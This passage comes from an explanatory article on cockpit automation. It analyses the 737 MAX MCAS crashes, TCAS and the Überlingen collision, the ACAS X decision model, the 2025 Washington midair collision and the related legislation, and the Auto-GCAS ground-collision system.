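On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's column to warn of a stall, ran throughout. MCAS activated 12 times before the crew used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the problem began. They trimmed with the hand wheel beside their seats and landed safely. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure, and off-duty pilots were aboard to help. But the captain's log entry left out both the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the speed and altitude warnings and released the aircraft for flight.

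A missing alert made the pilots' job harder. Boeing had intended every MAX to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display. KNKT found that if the message had appeared, the crew would most likely have reported it, and the matching maintenance task would have exposed the bad sensor.

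#### Eleven minutes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, followed by alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude, but this didn't help because the radar display showed the altitude the aircraft itself transmitted.

MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the crew retracted the flaps, and ran for ten seconds. The captain then asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS for almost three minutes. The crew had no way of knowing that this had stopped it. They retracted the flaps a second time, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed as soon as the flaps were in.

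Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed against it each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. This was harder because the captain's switch moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At one point, MCAS moved the trim down by about 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to restore it.

Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it. The checklist could not solve the problem, and one step required the crew to compare airspeeds in stable, trimmed flight, which MCAS made impossible. The crew had reported a "flight control problem" but had not declared an emergency, and controllers gave them eight heading changes.

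About a minute before the crash, the captain handed over control without mentioning the constant need to trim. The first officer trimmed in short bursts. The trim was at 5.4 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down, when the following sequence began.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Trim position reached | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Pull on the column |
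|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | – |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. The pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that US rules let a design require of a pilot for a short time. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and it hit the Java Sea.

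#### Why the crew did not use the procedure

Under the existing "runaway stabiliser" checklist, pilots cut power to the trim motor when the stabiliser moves without a command. Boeing expected crews to recognise a false MCAS activation as such a runaway. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, then remained inactive for five seconds. Another automatic function, the Speed Trim System, also moves the stabiliser in normal flight, so a turning trim wheel was not unusual. KNKT adds that the noise of the stick shaker may have covered the sound of the wheel.

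### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On November 6, 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin. It described nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway checklist. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but Boeing named it a few days later in a separate message to operators.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019, with 157 people aboard. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (EAIB, 2019) places the crash 28 nautical miles south-east of the airport, about six minutes after take-off. According to the Ethiopian state news agency (ENA, 2022), the transport minister said the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off.

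The flight recorder shows that just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot, which disconnected after about half a minute. With the flaps now up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1. The pilots trimmed back only to 2.4. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and moved the trim down to 0.4, and the pilots brought it back to 2.3.

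About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the trim cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They were far quicker than either Lion Air crew. When the computer sent a third command, the stabiliser did not move.

After the pilots stopped MCAS, the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and both had to keep pulling on the column. On earlier 737s, they could have cut off the automatic trim and kept their electric trim switches, but on the MAX either cutout switch disabled both. Stopping MCAS therefore also removed the quickest way to undo what it had done. The first officer tried the remaining control, the hand wheel, and reported that it was not working. Air pressing on the stabiliser makes the wheel harder to turn as speed rises, and pulling hard on the column adds to the load. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum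 permitted speed.

Boeing's bulletin had noted that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the column forces before cutting the power. The order of these steps was decisive, and a crew had to remember it from that note while the stick shaker was running.

After about two and a half minutes, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had presumably restored the power. The inputs moved the trim from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and moved it to 1.0. The nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the crew could not recover.

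### How the hazard assessment went wrong

Boeing had assessed the danger of a false activation in 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Pilots in a simulator dealt with it easily, and Boeing rated the hazard in normal flight as "major". "Major" ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and guidance allows such a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours.

In March 2016, Boeing decided that the MAX needed more help near a stall at low speed and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. It reviewed the rating and kept it. KNKT describes this review inconsistently. It repeats Boeing's statement that pilots tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it "minor", but also finds that nobody had simulated 2.5 degrees.

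Because the hazard was rated "major", Boeing did not have to trace the causes of a failure systematically. Such an analysis could have shown that one sensor was enough to set off the whole sequence. The rating also allowed the function to rely on a single sensor.

Several assumptions held the rating up, and KNKT checked them against the two Lion Air flights.

- **Speed of response.** Boeing followed FAA guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 did pull back in under two seconds, but pulling did not stop MCAS, and the captain began trimming only after ten.
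- **A single symptom.** The simulator tests moved the stabiliser and nothing else. A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker and false speed and altitude warnings.
- **Repetition.** Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because pilots would trim each one out. Neither Lion Air crew did so consistently.

KNKT acknowledges that these assumptions followed industry guidance at the time. The method assumed that the crew would respond correctly and excluded human error from the probability calculation.

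Boeing's records suggest that whether a single sensor was reliable enough depended on how the hazard was rated. The 737 fleet had 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times below the limit for a "major" hazard and roughly at the limit for a "hazardous" one. But a failure that can destroy the aircraft is "catastrophic", and the limit for that category is one in a billion hours, so the sensor failed about 100 times too often to be relied on alone.

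MCAS was also less useful than its authority over the aircraft suggests. In 2020, US, Canadian and European regulators reviewed test flights with MCAS switched off and suggested that the MAX might have met certification standards without it. In the activation rule, the harm of a missed activation (M) was therefore modest. The harm of a needless activation (F) looked small only because Boeing assumed that the crew would stop it.

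The FAA was poorly placed to correct any of this. Boeing told the agency's flight-test staff about the larger movement and updated one system description, but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known of the change, and that the FAA did not sufficiently oversee the certification work it had delegated to Boeing.

### Left out of the manuals

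Also in March 2016, Boeing began proposing to the FAA that the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737 omit MCAS. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal flight, and that existing procedures covered any failure. A US rule also bars manuals from containing information unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. The FAA agreed to the omission but did not formally record the reasoning in minutes, and its training report of July 2017 did not list MCAS among the differences.

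In its hazard assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false activation. It also decided, with the FAA's agreement, that those pilots did not need to know the function existed, and nobody told them about it. The ethical fault lies in combining these decisions. Either might be defensible alone, because a manufacturer can reasonably leave a background function out of the manual if safety does not depend on the crew's response to it, and can reasonably rely on pilots it has prepared.

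Boeing's best defence is that pilots do not need to know why the stabiliser is moving to switch it off, as the crew on the flight to Jakarta showed. But this requires them to recognise the fault as a runaway, and Boeing's training for the move to the MAX did not repeat the runaway procedure. Experienced 737 pilots not only lacked information but had also learned to stop nose-down trim by pulling the column, which no longer worked.

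The point applies fully to Lion Air 610. By the time of Ethiopian 302, Boeing had disclosed MCAS and issued instructions, but pilots still had to carry out the procedure quickly and in the right order, without having been required to practice it in a simulator.

### Design, maintenance or crew?

KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. They include the assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the missing guidance and alert, the miscalibration, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. Both pilots had shown related weaknesses in training, the captain in teamwork and the first officer in handling the aircraft and choosing checklists.

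The dispute over Ethiopian 302 is sharper. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" caused by false sensor data. The American and French investigators, who took part in the inquiry, each published separate comments, which Flightradar24 called highly unusual.

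The NTSB (2022) released its comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to the claim that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It thought a crew that managed the event properly with the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several findings, including why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical fault dating from production, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

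Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants thought pilot performance played an even greater role than the design. There is evidence that pilot performance mattered. The Ethiopian crew left the engines near full power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn, and cut off the electric trim before using it fully. Other pilots can learn less from an investigation that leaves this out.

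Even if a good crew could have saved the aircraft, that does not settle what a designer may assume about crews in general. Three crews are known to have faced repeated false activations, and only one landed, after almost four minutes and with extra help. The crews' performance probably explains which aircraft survived, but the design explains why a single failed sensor put all three in that position. The design is the more important factor because every MAX in service shared it.

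### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and in the United States the grounding lasted about 20 months. Boeing announced three main changes to MCAS: both sensors must agree before it turns on, it activates only once in response to a false angle reading, and pilots can always override its maximum movement with the control column. Regulators also required changes to alerts, manuals and training.

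| Fault | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS stays off if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more | Both sensors could be wrong in the same way |
| Activation repeated after each reset | One activation for each period of high measured angle | A false activation can still happen once |
| The stabiliser could overpower the elevators | The column can always counteract MCAS | The pilot still has to notice and pull |
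| The disagreement alert was missing | The alert works on every aircraft | A failed sensor still sets off other warnings |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Manuals describe it, and simulator training is compulsory | Rarely used skills fade |

The sensor comparison alone would have prevented both accidents, since the readings differed by 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by almost 60 degrees on Ethiopian 302. Identifying which sensor is wrong requires a third, but this matters little for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft normally with it switched off.

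If the comparison between the two sensors fails, for example because a repair shop miscalibrated both by the same amount, MCAS could activate needlessly, but only once, and the crew could hold the nose up by pulling back on the control column. Safety therefore no longer depends on the pilots finding the right checklist within seconds. They still have to fly the aircraft through a stall warning and false airspeeds, because a bad sensor causes those whether or not MCAS activates.

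## Collision avoidance in the air: Überlingen and after

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) starts by itself, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, but on most aircraft it cannot move the controls. A synthetic voice tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has to carry out the instruction. TCAS is therefore an advisory system, though current rules leave pilots little freedom to refuse the advice. It follows fixed rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up instructions in a table that engineers computed in advance, and it does not learn in flight either.

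An FAA booklet on TCAS traces the system to collisions over the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. After the Cerritos collision, Congress required TCAS on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. Designs from around 1970 had worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because they expected so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing the alarms.

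### How TCAS works

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes the version that most airliners carried in 2002.

1. The TCAS computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio units that also answer ground radar.
2. The delay in each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply itself usually contains the other aircraft's altitude.
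3. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, and repeats this every second.
4. If the aircraft will pass too close in height and the time falls below a first threshold (48 seconds above 20,000 feet), the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but not to manoeuvre.
5. Below a second threshold (35 seconds), the crew gets a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

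In the recorded data from Überlingen, the distance between the two aircraft fell from 11.97 to 9.94 nautical miles in ten seconds, a closing speed of about 0.2 nautical miles per second. Dividing 9.94 by that speed gives an estimate of 49 seconds, and TCAS issued the traffic advisory when the aircraft were that distance apart. Fourteen seconds later the distance was 7.11 miles, the estimate was 35 seconds, and TCAS issued the resolution advisories. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that. When two aircraft drift together slowly, they can be very close while the estimated time is still long, so TCAS also issues alerts within a fixed minimum distance.

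The design assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS issues a stronger instruction to reach 2,500 feet per minute, and allows half the reaction time. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and a wrong altitude in a reply can lead to a wrong instruction. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS causes some near-collisions but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system.

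On most aircraft, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the instruction by hand. In 2009 Airbus introduced a function on the A380 that flies it automatically, and later added the function to its other airliners. A traffic advisory arms the function. If a resolution advisory follows while the autopilot is engaged, the autopilot adjusts the climb or descent to the required rate, then levels the aircraft off when the conflict is over. If the pilot is flying by hand, the display shows guidance to follow. This is overridable action because the crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The function removes the delay and excessive manoeuvres of a startled pilot, but it would also follow an instruction based on a false altitude before anyone had assessed it.

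### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks near Lake Constance, in German airspace handled by Swiss controllers in Zurich. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. The other was a DHL Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people died.

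#### The control room

One controller was working in Zurich, with an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. A second controller had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies and had to move between them to talk to the crew of a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

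Technicians were changing the computer system that night, which weakened several safeguards. The radar ran in a fallback mode that did not automatically match new aircraft to their flight plans. The visual warning of an approaching conflict, which should appear two minutes ahead, was off. A memo mentioned the fallback mode but did not state that it removed the warning. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off, and no notice had mentioned this.

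Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a conflict alert just over two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but could not get through. The rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before contacting aircraft outside their area, so they did not try to warn the crews on the emergency frequency.

#### The last minute

The Tupolev crew had watched the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first alert sounded. The BFU used the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS memory to reconstruct what followed.

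| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | – | First officer hands over the controls and leaves the seat | – |
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | – |
| 43 | – | – | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot is already pushing the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend" | – |
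| 34 | – | Captain switches off the autopilot and descends | – |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb instruction; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | – | – |
| 32 | – | – | An audible conflict alarm goes off, and nobody hears it |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | – | – |
| 29 | – | – | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the nose down again | – | – |
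| 22 | – | TCAS: "increase descent" | – |
| 13 | – | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Controller does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot again points out the instruction | – | – |
| 2 | – | Captain pushes the column fully forward | – |
| 1 | Pilot pulls back hard and applies full thrust | – | – |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | – |

The Tupolev crew was briefly undecided. The pilot eased the descent after the copilot's remark, and the controller's second order came one second later. The controller then reported traffic at "2 o'clock", to the right, although the Boeing was ahead to the left. This error probably made it harder for the crew to decide which instruction to believe.

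Nobody involved had complete information. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions, because the automatic link that could have reported them to the ground was not yet in use. The Tupolev crew did not know that the Boeing was also descending. The Boeing crew followed its instructions correctly but could not report them for 23 seconds, because the radio channel was busy.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, simulated the encounter and found that the first two TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller's plan would probably have worked too. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so the Boeing would have had roughly that much clearance if it had stayed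 level.

#### Which instruction to obey

The rules in force gave the Tupolev crew grounds for following either the resolution advisory (RA) or the controller. An attachment to an ICAO standard warned pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an RA, but ICAO's operating procedures preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Europe's joint aviation authorities came closest to a clear answer, that the pilot "should follow the RA" when it conflicted with the controller, but only in training guidance.

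The Tupolev's manual described looking outside and following the controller as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid, but another part prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it when it conflicted with a controller's clearance. Calling it a backup could easily mislead pilots, because a backup normally gives way to the primary system.

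Training widened the difference between the crews. The Boeing pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator. The Tupolev pilots had classroom lessons and cockpit familiarisation but no simulator training, and as far as their airline knew, they had never experienced a real TCAS event.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also named systemic causes, including the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich. The systemic causes explain more, because a crew under pressure will probably obey the familiar human voice unless rules and training have already established which instruction takes priority. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the control company.

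### Obeying the machine over the controller

ICAO rewrote its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' site Code7700, notes that pilots trained in the United States already worked this way before ICAO made the change.

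In the last half-minute, TCAS has an advantage over a controller because it coordinates both aircraft at once, while a controller has to speak to the crews one after the other. It also updates its estimate every second, while the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. Even if the two sources were equally good, pilots would need a fixed rule for which to follow, since mixing two sound plans can be worse than following either one.

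The drawback is that a crew may have to follow an instruction whose reasons it cannot check. This is in tension with Billings's principle that the pilot must be in command. Pilots keep some of that command because they may disregard an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and in practice a ground-proximity warning takes priority over TCAS. But except in unusual cases, they must follow TCAS over their own judgement of the traffic, and the safety studies support this rule.

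#### Changing the reversal logic

A rule cannot guarantee that crews obey TCAS, so engineers also changed how it responds when one crew manoeuvres against its instruction. The computers at Überlingen could already reverse an instruction, for example from "descend" to "climb", if the first one was no longer going to work. But the version in use could fail to do so when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within about 100 feet of each other in height, as the Boeing and the Tupolev did. Both computers kept their original instructions and strengthened them, so the Boeing descended faster while the Tupolev was also descending.

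European specialists had drafted a correction to TCAS before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have reversed the instructions, and the Boeing would have cleared the Tupolev if the Boeing's crew had responded. The problem had already appeared in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided. There too, one crew had manoeuvred against its TCAS instruction.

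The correction became part of Version 7.1, whose standard appeared in June 2008. The European Union gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it, more than 13 years after the collision. The reference text *TCAS II version 7.1* describes the change as transparent to flight crews, meaning they need not do anything differently. That description is more defensible than Boeing's silence about MCAS, because pilots already know that TCAS can reverse an instruction and how to respond.

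### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a large set of rules and adjusted them over the years, so fixing one kind of encounter could make the logic handle another worse. For ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, designers instead specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the best instruction for every situation.

The model is a Markov decision process. In such a process, the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken now. A situation, or state, in ACAS X includes the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any instruction already in force. The best action satisfies this recursion:

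**J(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + sum over s' of P(s'|s,a)J(s')]**

- **s** is the present state, and **a** is an action, such as giving no instruction or saying "climb".
- **c(s,a)** is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s. Unnecessary instructions and reversals have small costs.
- **s'** is a possible next state, and **P(s'|s,a)** is the probability of reaching it from s after action a.
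- **J(s')** is the lowest expected total cost from that next state onward, and **J(s)** is the same quantity for the present state.
- **min over a** means choosing the action with the lowest total.

The calculation runs backwards from the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known. In an invented example, a collision has a cost of 1,000, a safe pass 0, and a climb instruction 5. If the aircraft are still on a collision course shortly before closest approach, the chance of collision without an instruction is 30%, for an expected cost of 300. With a climb instruction, the chance falls to 3.5%, for an expected cost of 5 + 35 = 40. The climb has the lower expected cost, so J for this state is 40.

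One step earlier, the aircraft have a 10% chance of reaching that late state and a 90% chance of diverging safely if the computer waits. If it says "climb" instead, the chance of reaching the late state falls to 1%.

- Waiting costs 0 + 0.1 × 40 = **4**.
- Climbing costs 5 + 0.01 × 40 = **5.4**.

So the computer waits, and J for the earlier state is 4. If the two chances were 20% and 2%, the cost would be 8 for waiting and 5.8 for climbing, so the computer would give the instruction at once. The recursion extends the activation rule by including the option of acting later. Waiting is worthwhile in the original case only because a late climb usually works. If no late climb were possible, the cost would be 300 for the late state, 30 for waiting and 8 for an immediate climb.

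Engineers repeat this step for a very large number of states and store the results in a table. In flight, the computer estimates the current state and looks up the costs of the available actions. Because its sensors are imperfect, it takes a weighted average of each action's cost across several states that fit the readings, then picks the action with the lowest average.

This method handles some of the uncertainty that TCAS did not account for at Überlingen. The model can include the chance that a pilot responds late or not at all, whereas the older logic mostly projects the flight paths forward on the assumption that crews will comply. Designers can also change a penalty and recompute the table without rewriting the rules. But the table is optimal only for the model behind it. If the probabilities are wrong, or the designers set the penalty for a needless instruction too high, the computer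 will consistently give instructions based on that mistake. People still have to set the penalties by judging how many false alarms a prevented collision is worth.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

In 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Unlike at Überlingen, where a crew did not follow a TCAS instruction, TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because it was designed to suppress such instructions near the ground.

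The heights below which TCAS falls silent appear in the Tupolev manual that BFU reproduced.

| Height above ground | What TCAS withholds |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Instructions to increase a descent |
| Below 900 feet descending, or 1,100 feet climbing | All resolution advisories |
| Below 400 feet descending, or 600 feet climbing | All spoken alerts |

The limits exist because a sudden descent at low height could make an aircraft hit the ground, and because aircraft near an airport routinely pass close to each other. An instruction during landing also distracts the pilots when they have the least time to spare.

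The jet's crew heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was already too low for TCAS to issue a resolution advisory. Just above the cut-off height, TCAS normally issues one about 15 seconds before closest approach. If the same setting had applied lower down, a pilot who took five seconds to respond would have had ten seconds to climb. By a rough calculation, that would have put the jet more than 200 feet above its actual path. The collision might then have been avoidable if TCAS had instructed the pilot to climb.

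The suppression was not necessarily a mistake. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit could pass only about 75 feet below a jet landing on that runway. Active resolution advisories would therefore have interrupted landings whenever a helicopter passed beneath an arriving jet. Pilots would soon have had reason to distrust the advisories, and controllers would have had to handle repeated aborted approaches.

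#### What the NTSB found

The NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path and had failed to review the route or act on evidence of the danger. FAA data included 85 especially close encounters between helicopters and airliners there from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB also blamed overreliance on visual separation, in which pilots agree to see and avoid each other. The helicopter crew had told the controller they could see the jet, but they did not avoid it.

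Other failures removed the remaining safety margin. One controller was handling both helicopters and local aeroplane traffic under a heavy workload. The helicopter was at almost 280 feet, well above its limit, and altimeter errors may have led its crew to think it was lower. The crew probably missed part of the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet because they were transmitting at the same time.

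The NTSB's main technical remedy is ADS-B In, a receiver that displays the positions other aircraft broadcast through a companion system, ADS-B Out. The NTSB estimates that suitable equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the collision would have been avoided if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. The longer warning makes that likely, but the pilots would still have had to notice the alert and identify the right aircraft at night.

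The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out. The Army had left it off for security reasons, although this was a training flight, and investigators found that it would not have worked even if switched on. The jet's TCAS still detected the helicopter, because it relies on transponder replies, and issued a traffic advisory.

### The ALERT Act

Congress has considered both changing the suppression heights and adding receivers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), known as the ALERT Act, contained several provisions on collision avoidance when introduced in February 2026.

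- The FAA would have 180 days to study whether ACAS Xa, the version for larger aircraft, could give alerts and instructions at lower heights. It would have to consider distraction during landing and the risk of conflicting alerts.
- Aircraft that must now carry TCAS would have to carry ACAS Xa. The successive deadlines allowed more than three and a half years for the final rule, and installation would come later.
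- Civil helicopters flying in the airspace around the busiest airports would have to carry ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft. The FAA would first have to get its technical standard finished.
- A committee drafting wider equipment rules would consider whether two independently verified data sources should be necessary before an instruction that overrides the controller.

The first provision matters because replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not by itself have solved the Washington problem. The current ACAS Xa standard also suppresses alerts near the ground. The last provision would bring voting to collision avoidance and, as voting usually does, could block a correct instruction when only one source is working.

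The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. On December 7, 2026, negotiators announced an agreement that combines parts of both. According to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026), the agreement directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X. This is weaker than the equipment rules in the original House bill.

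The agreement is firmer on ADS-B In. Aircraft already required to broadcast their position would have to carry it by the end of 2031. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that the military's exemption from broadcasting would no longer cover routine and training flights. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported on December 8 that Congress had not yet passed the agreement. Its sponsors expected to attach it to a year-end spending package.

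## Systems that take control from a pilot in an emergency

TCAS usually leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, so it cannot help a crew that has passed out. Two other systems follow fixed rules to fly the aircraft themselves. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) pulls a fighter jet away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a small private aircraft to an airport and lands it.

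### Auto-GCAS

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice the danger in time or cannot avoid it. A fighter pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious after a tight turn has drained blood from the brain. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

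Older systems only warned the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2015), this was not enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms, pilots could misread them or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force introduced on F-16s in 2014, takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

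1. The computer takes the aircraft's position from GPS and looks up the height of the surrounding ground in a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain ahead.
3. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move together as the moment for a recovery approaches.
4. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
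5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

#### Three requirements, in order

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for an open-source civil version, illustrates the first with a computer that disables itself if it cannot confirm the aircraft's attitude, because a pull-up based on a false attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. The original MCAS would have failed this requirement because it kept acting on false readings from one sensor.

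Preventing collisions is the purpose of Auto-GCAS but its last priority, because pilots can switch the system off, and they will if it keeps interrupting them. The activation rule on its own would favour acting on weak evidence, since a collision usually kills the pilot and a needless pull-up usually does little harm. According to AFRL, the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. If a version that acted on weaker evidence could prevent all of them, but annoyed one pilot in ten into switching it off, it would prevent only about 90%.

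The ranking also determines when the system activates. The second requirement prevents it from acting early, and the third sets the latest moment at which it can act. To find the interval between these limits, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The resulting interval, which engineers call the nuisance budget, begins when a recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. Waiting also makes the trigger more accurate, because a pilot who is going to pull up will usually have done so by then.

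The harder an aircraft can pull up, the longer the system can wait before taking control. For example, a hypothetical jet diving at 400 knots and 30 degrees would lose about 470 feet in a 5-g recovery, so the system could start it as late as 1.4 seconds before impact. A 2-g recovery would lose about 1,800 feet and would have to start more than five seconds before impact, when an alert pilot may still be planning to pull up. These figures ignore the time needed to roll level and build up force.

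Civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g, which limits how sharply they can pull an aircraft up to avoid terrain. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found that letting the computer choose among several escape maneuvers partly solves this problem. Slower aircraft climb poorly but turn quickly, so a climbing turn to the left or right may clear terrain that a straight climb would not. Their experimental system produced few needless activations in 61 hours of test flying, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

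#### Pilots saved, and needless activations

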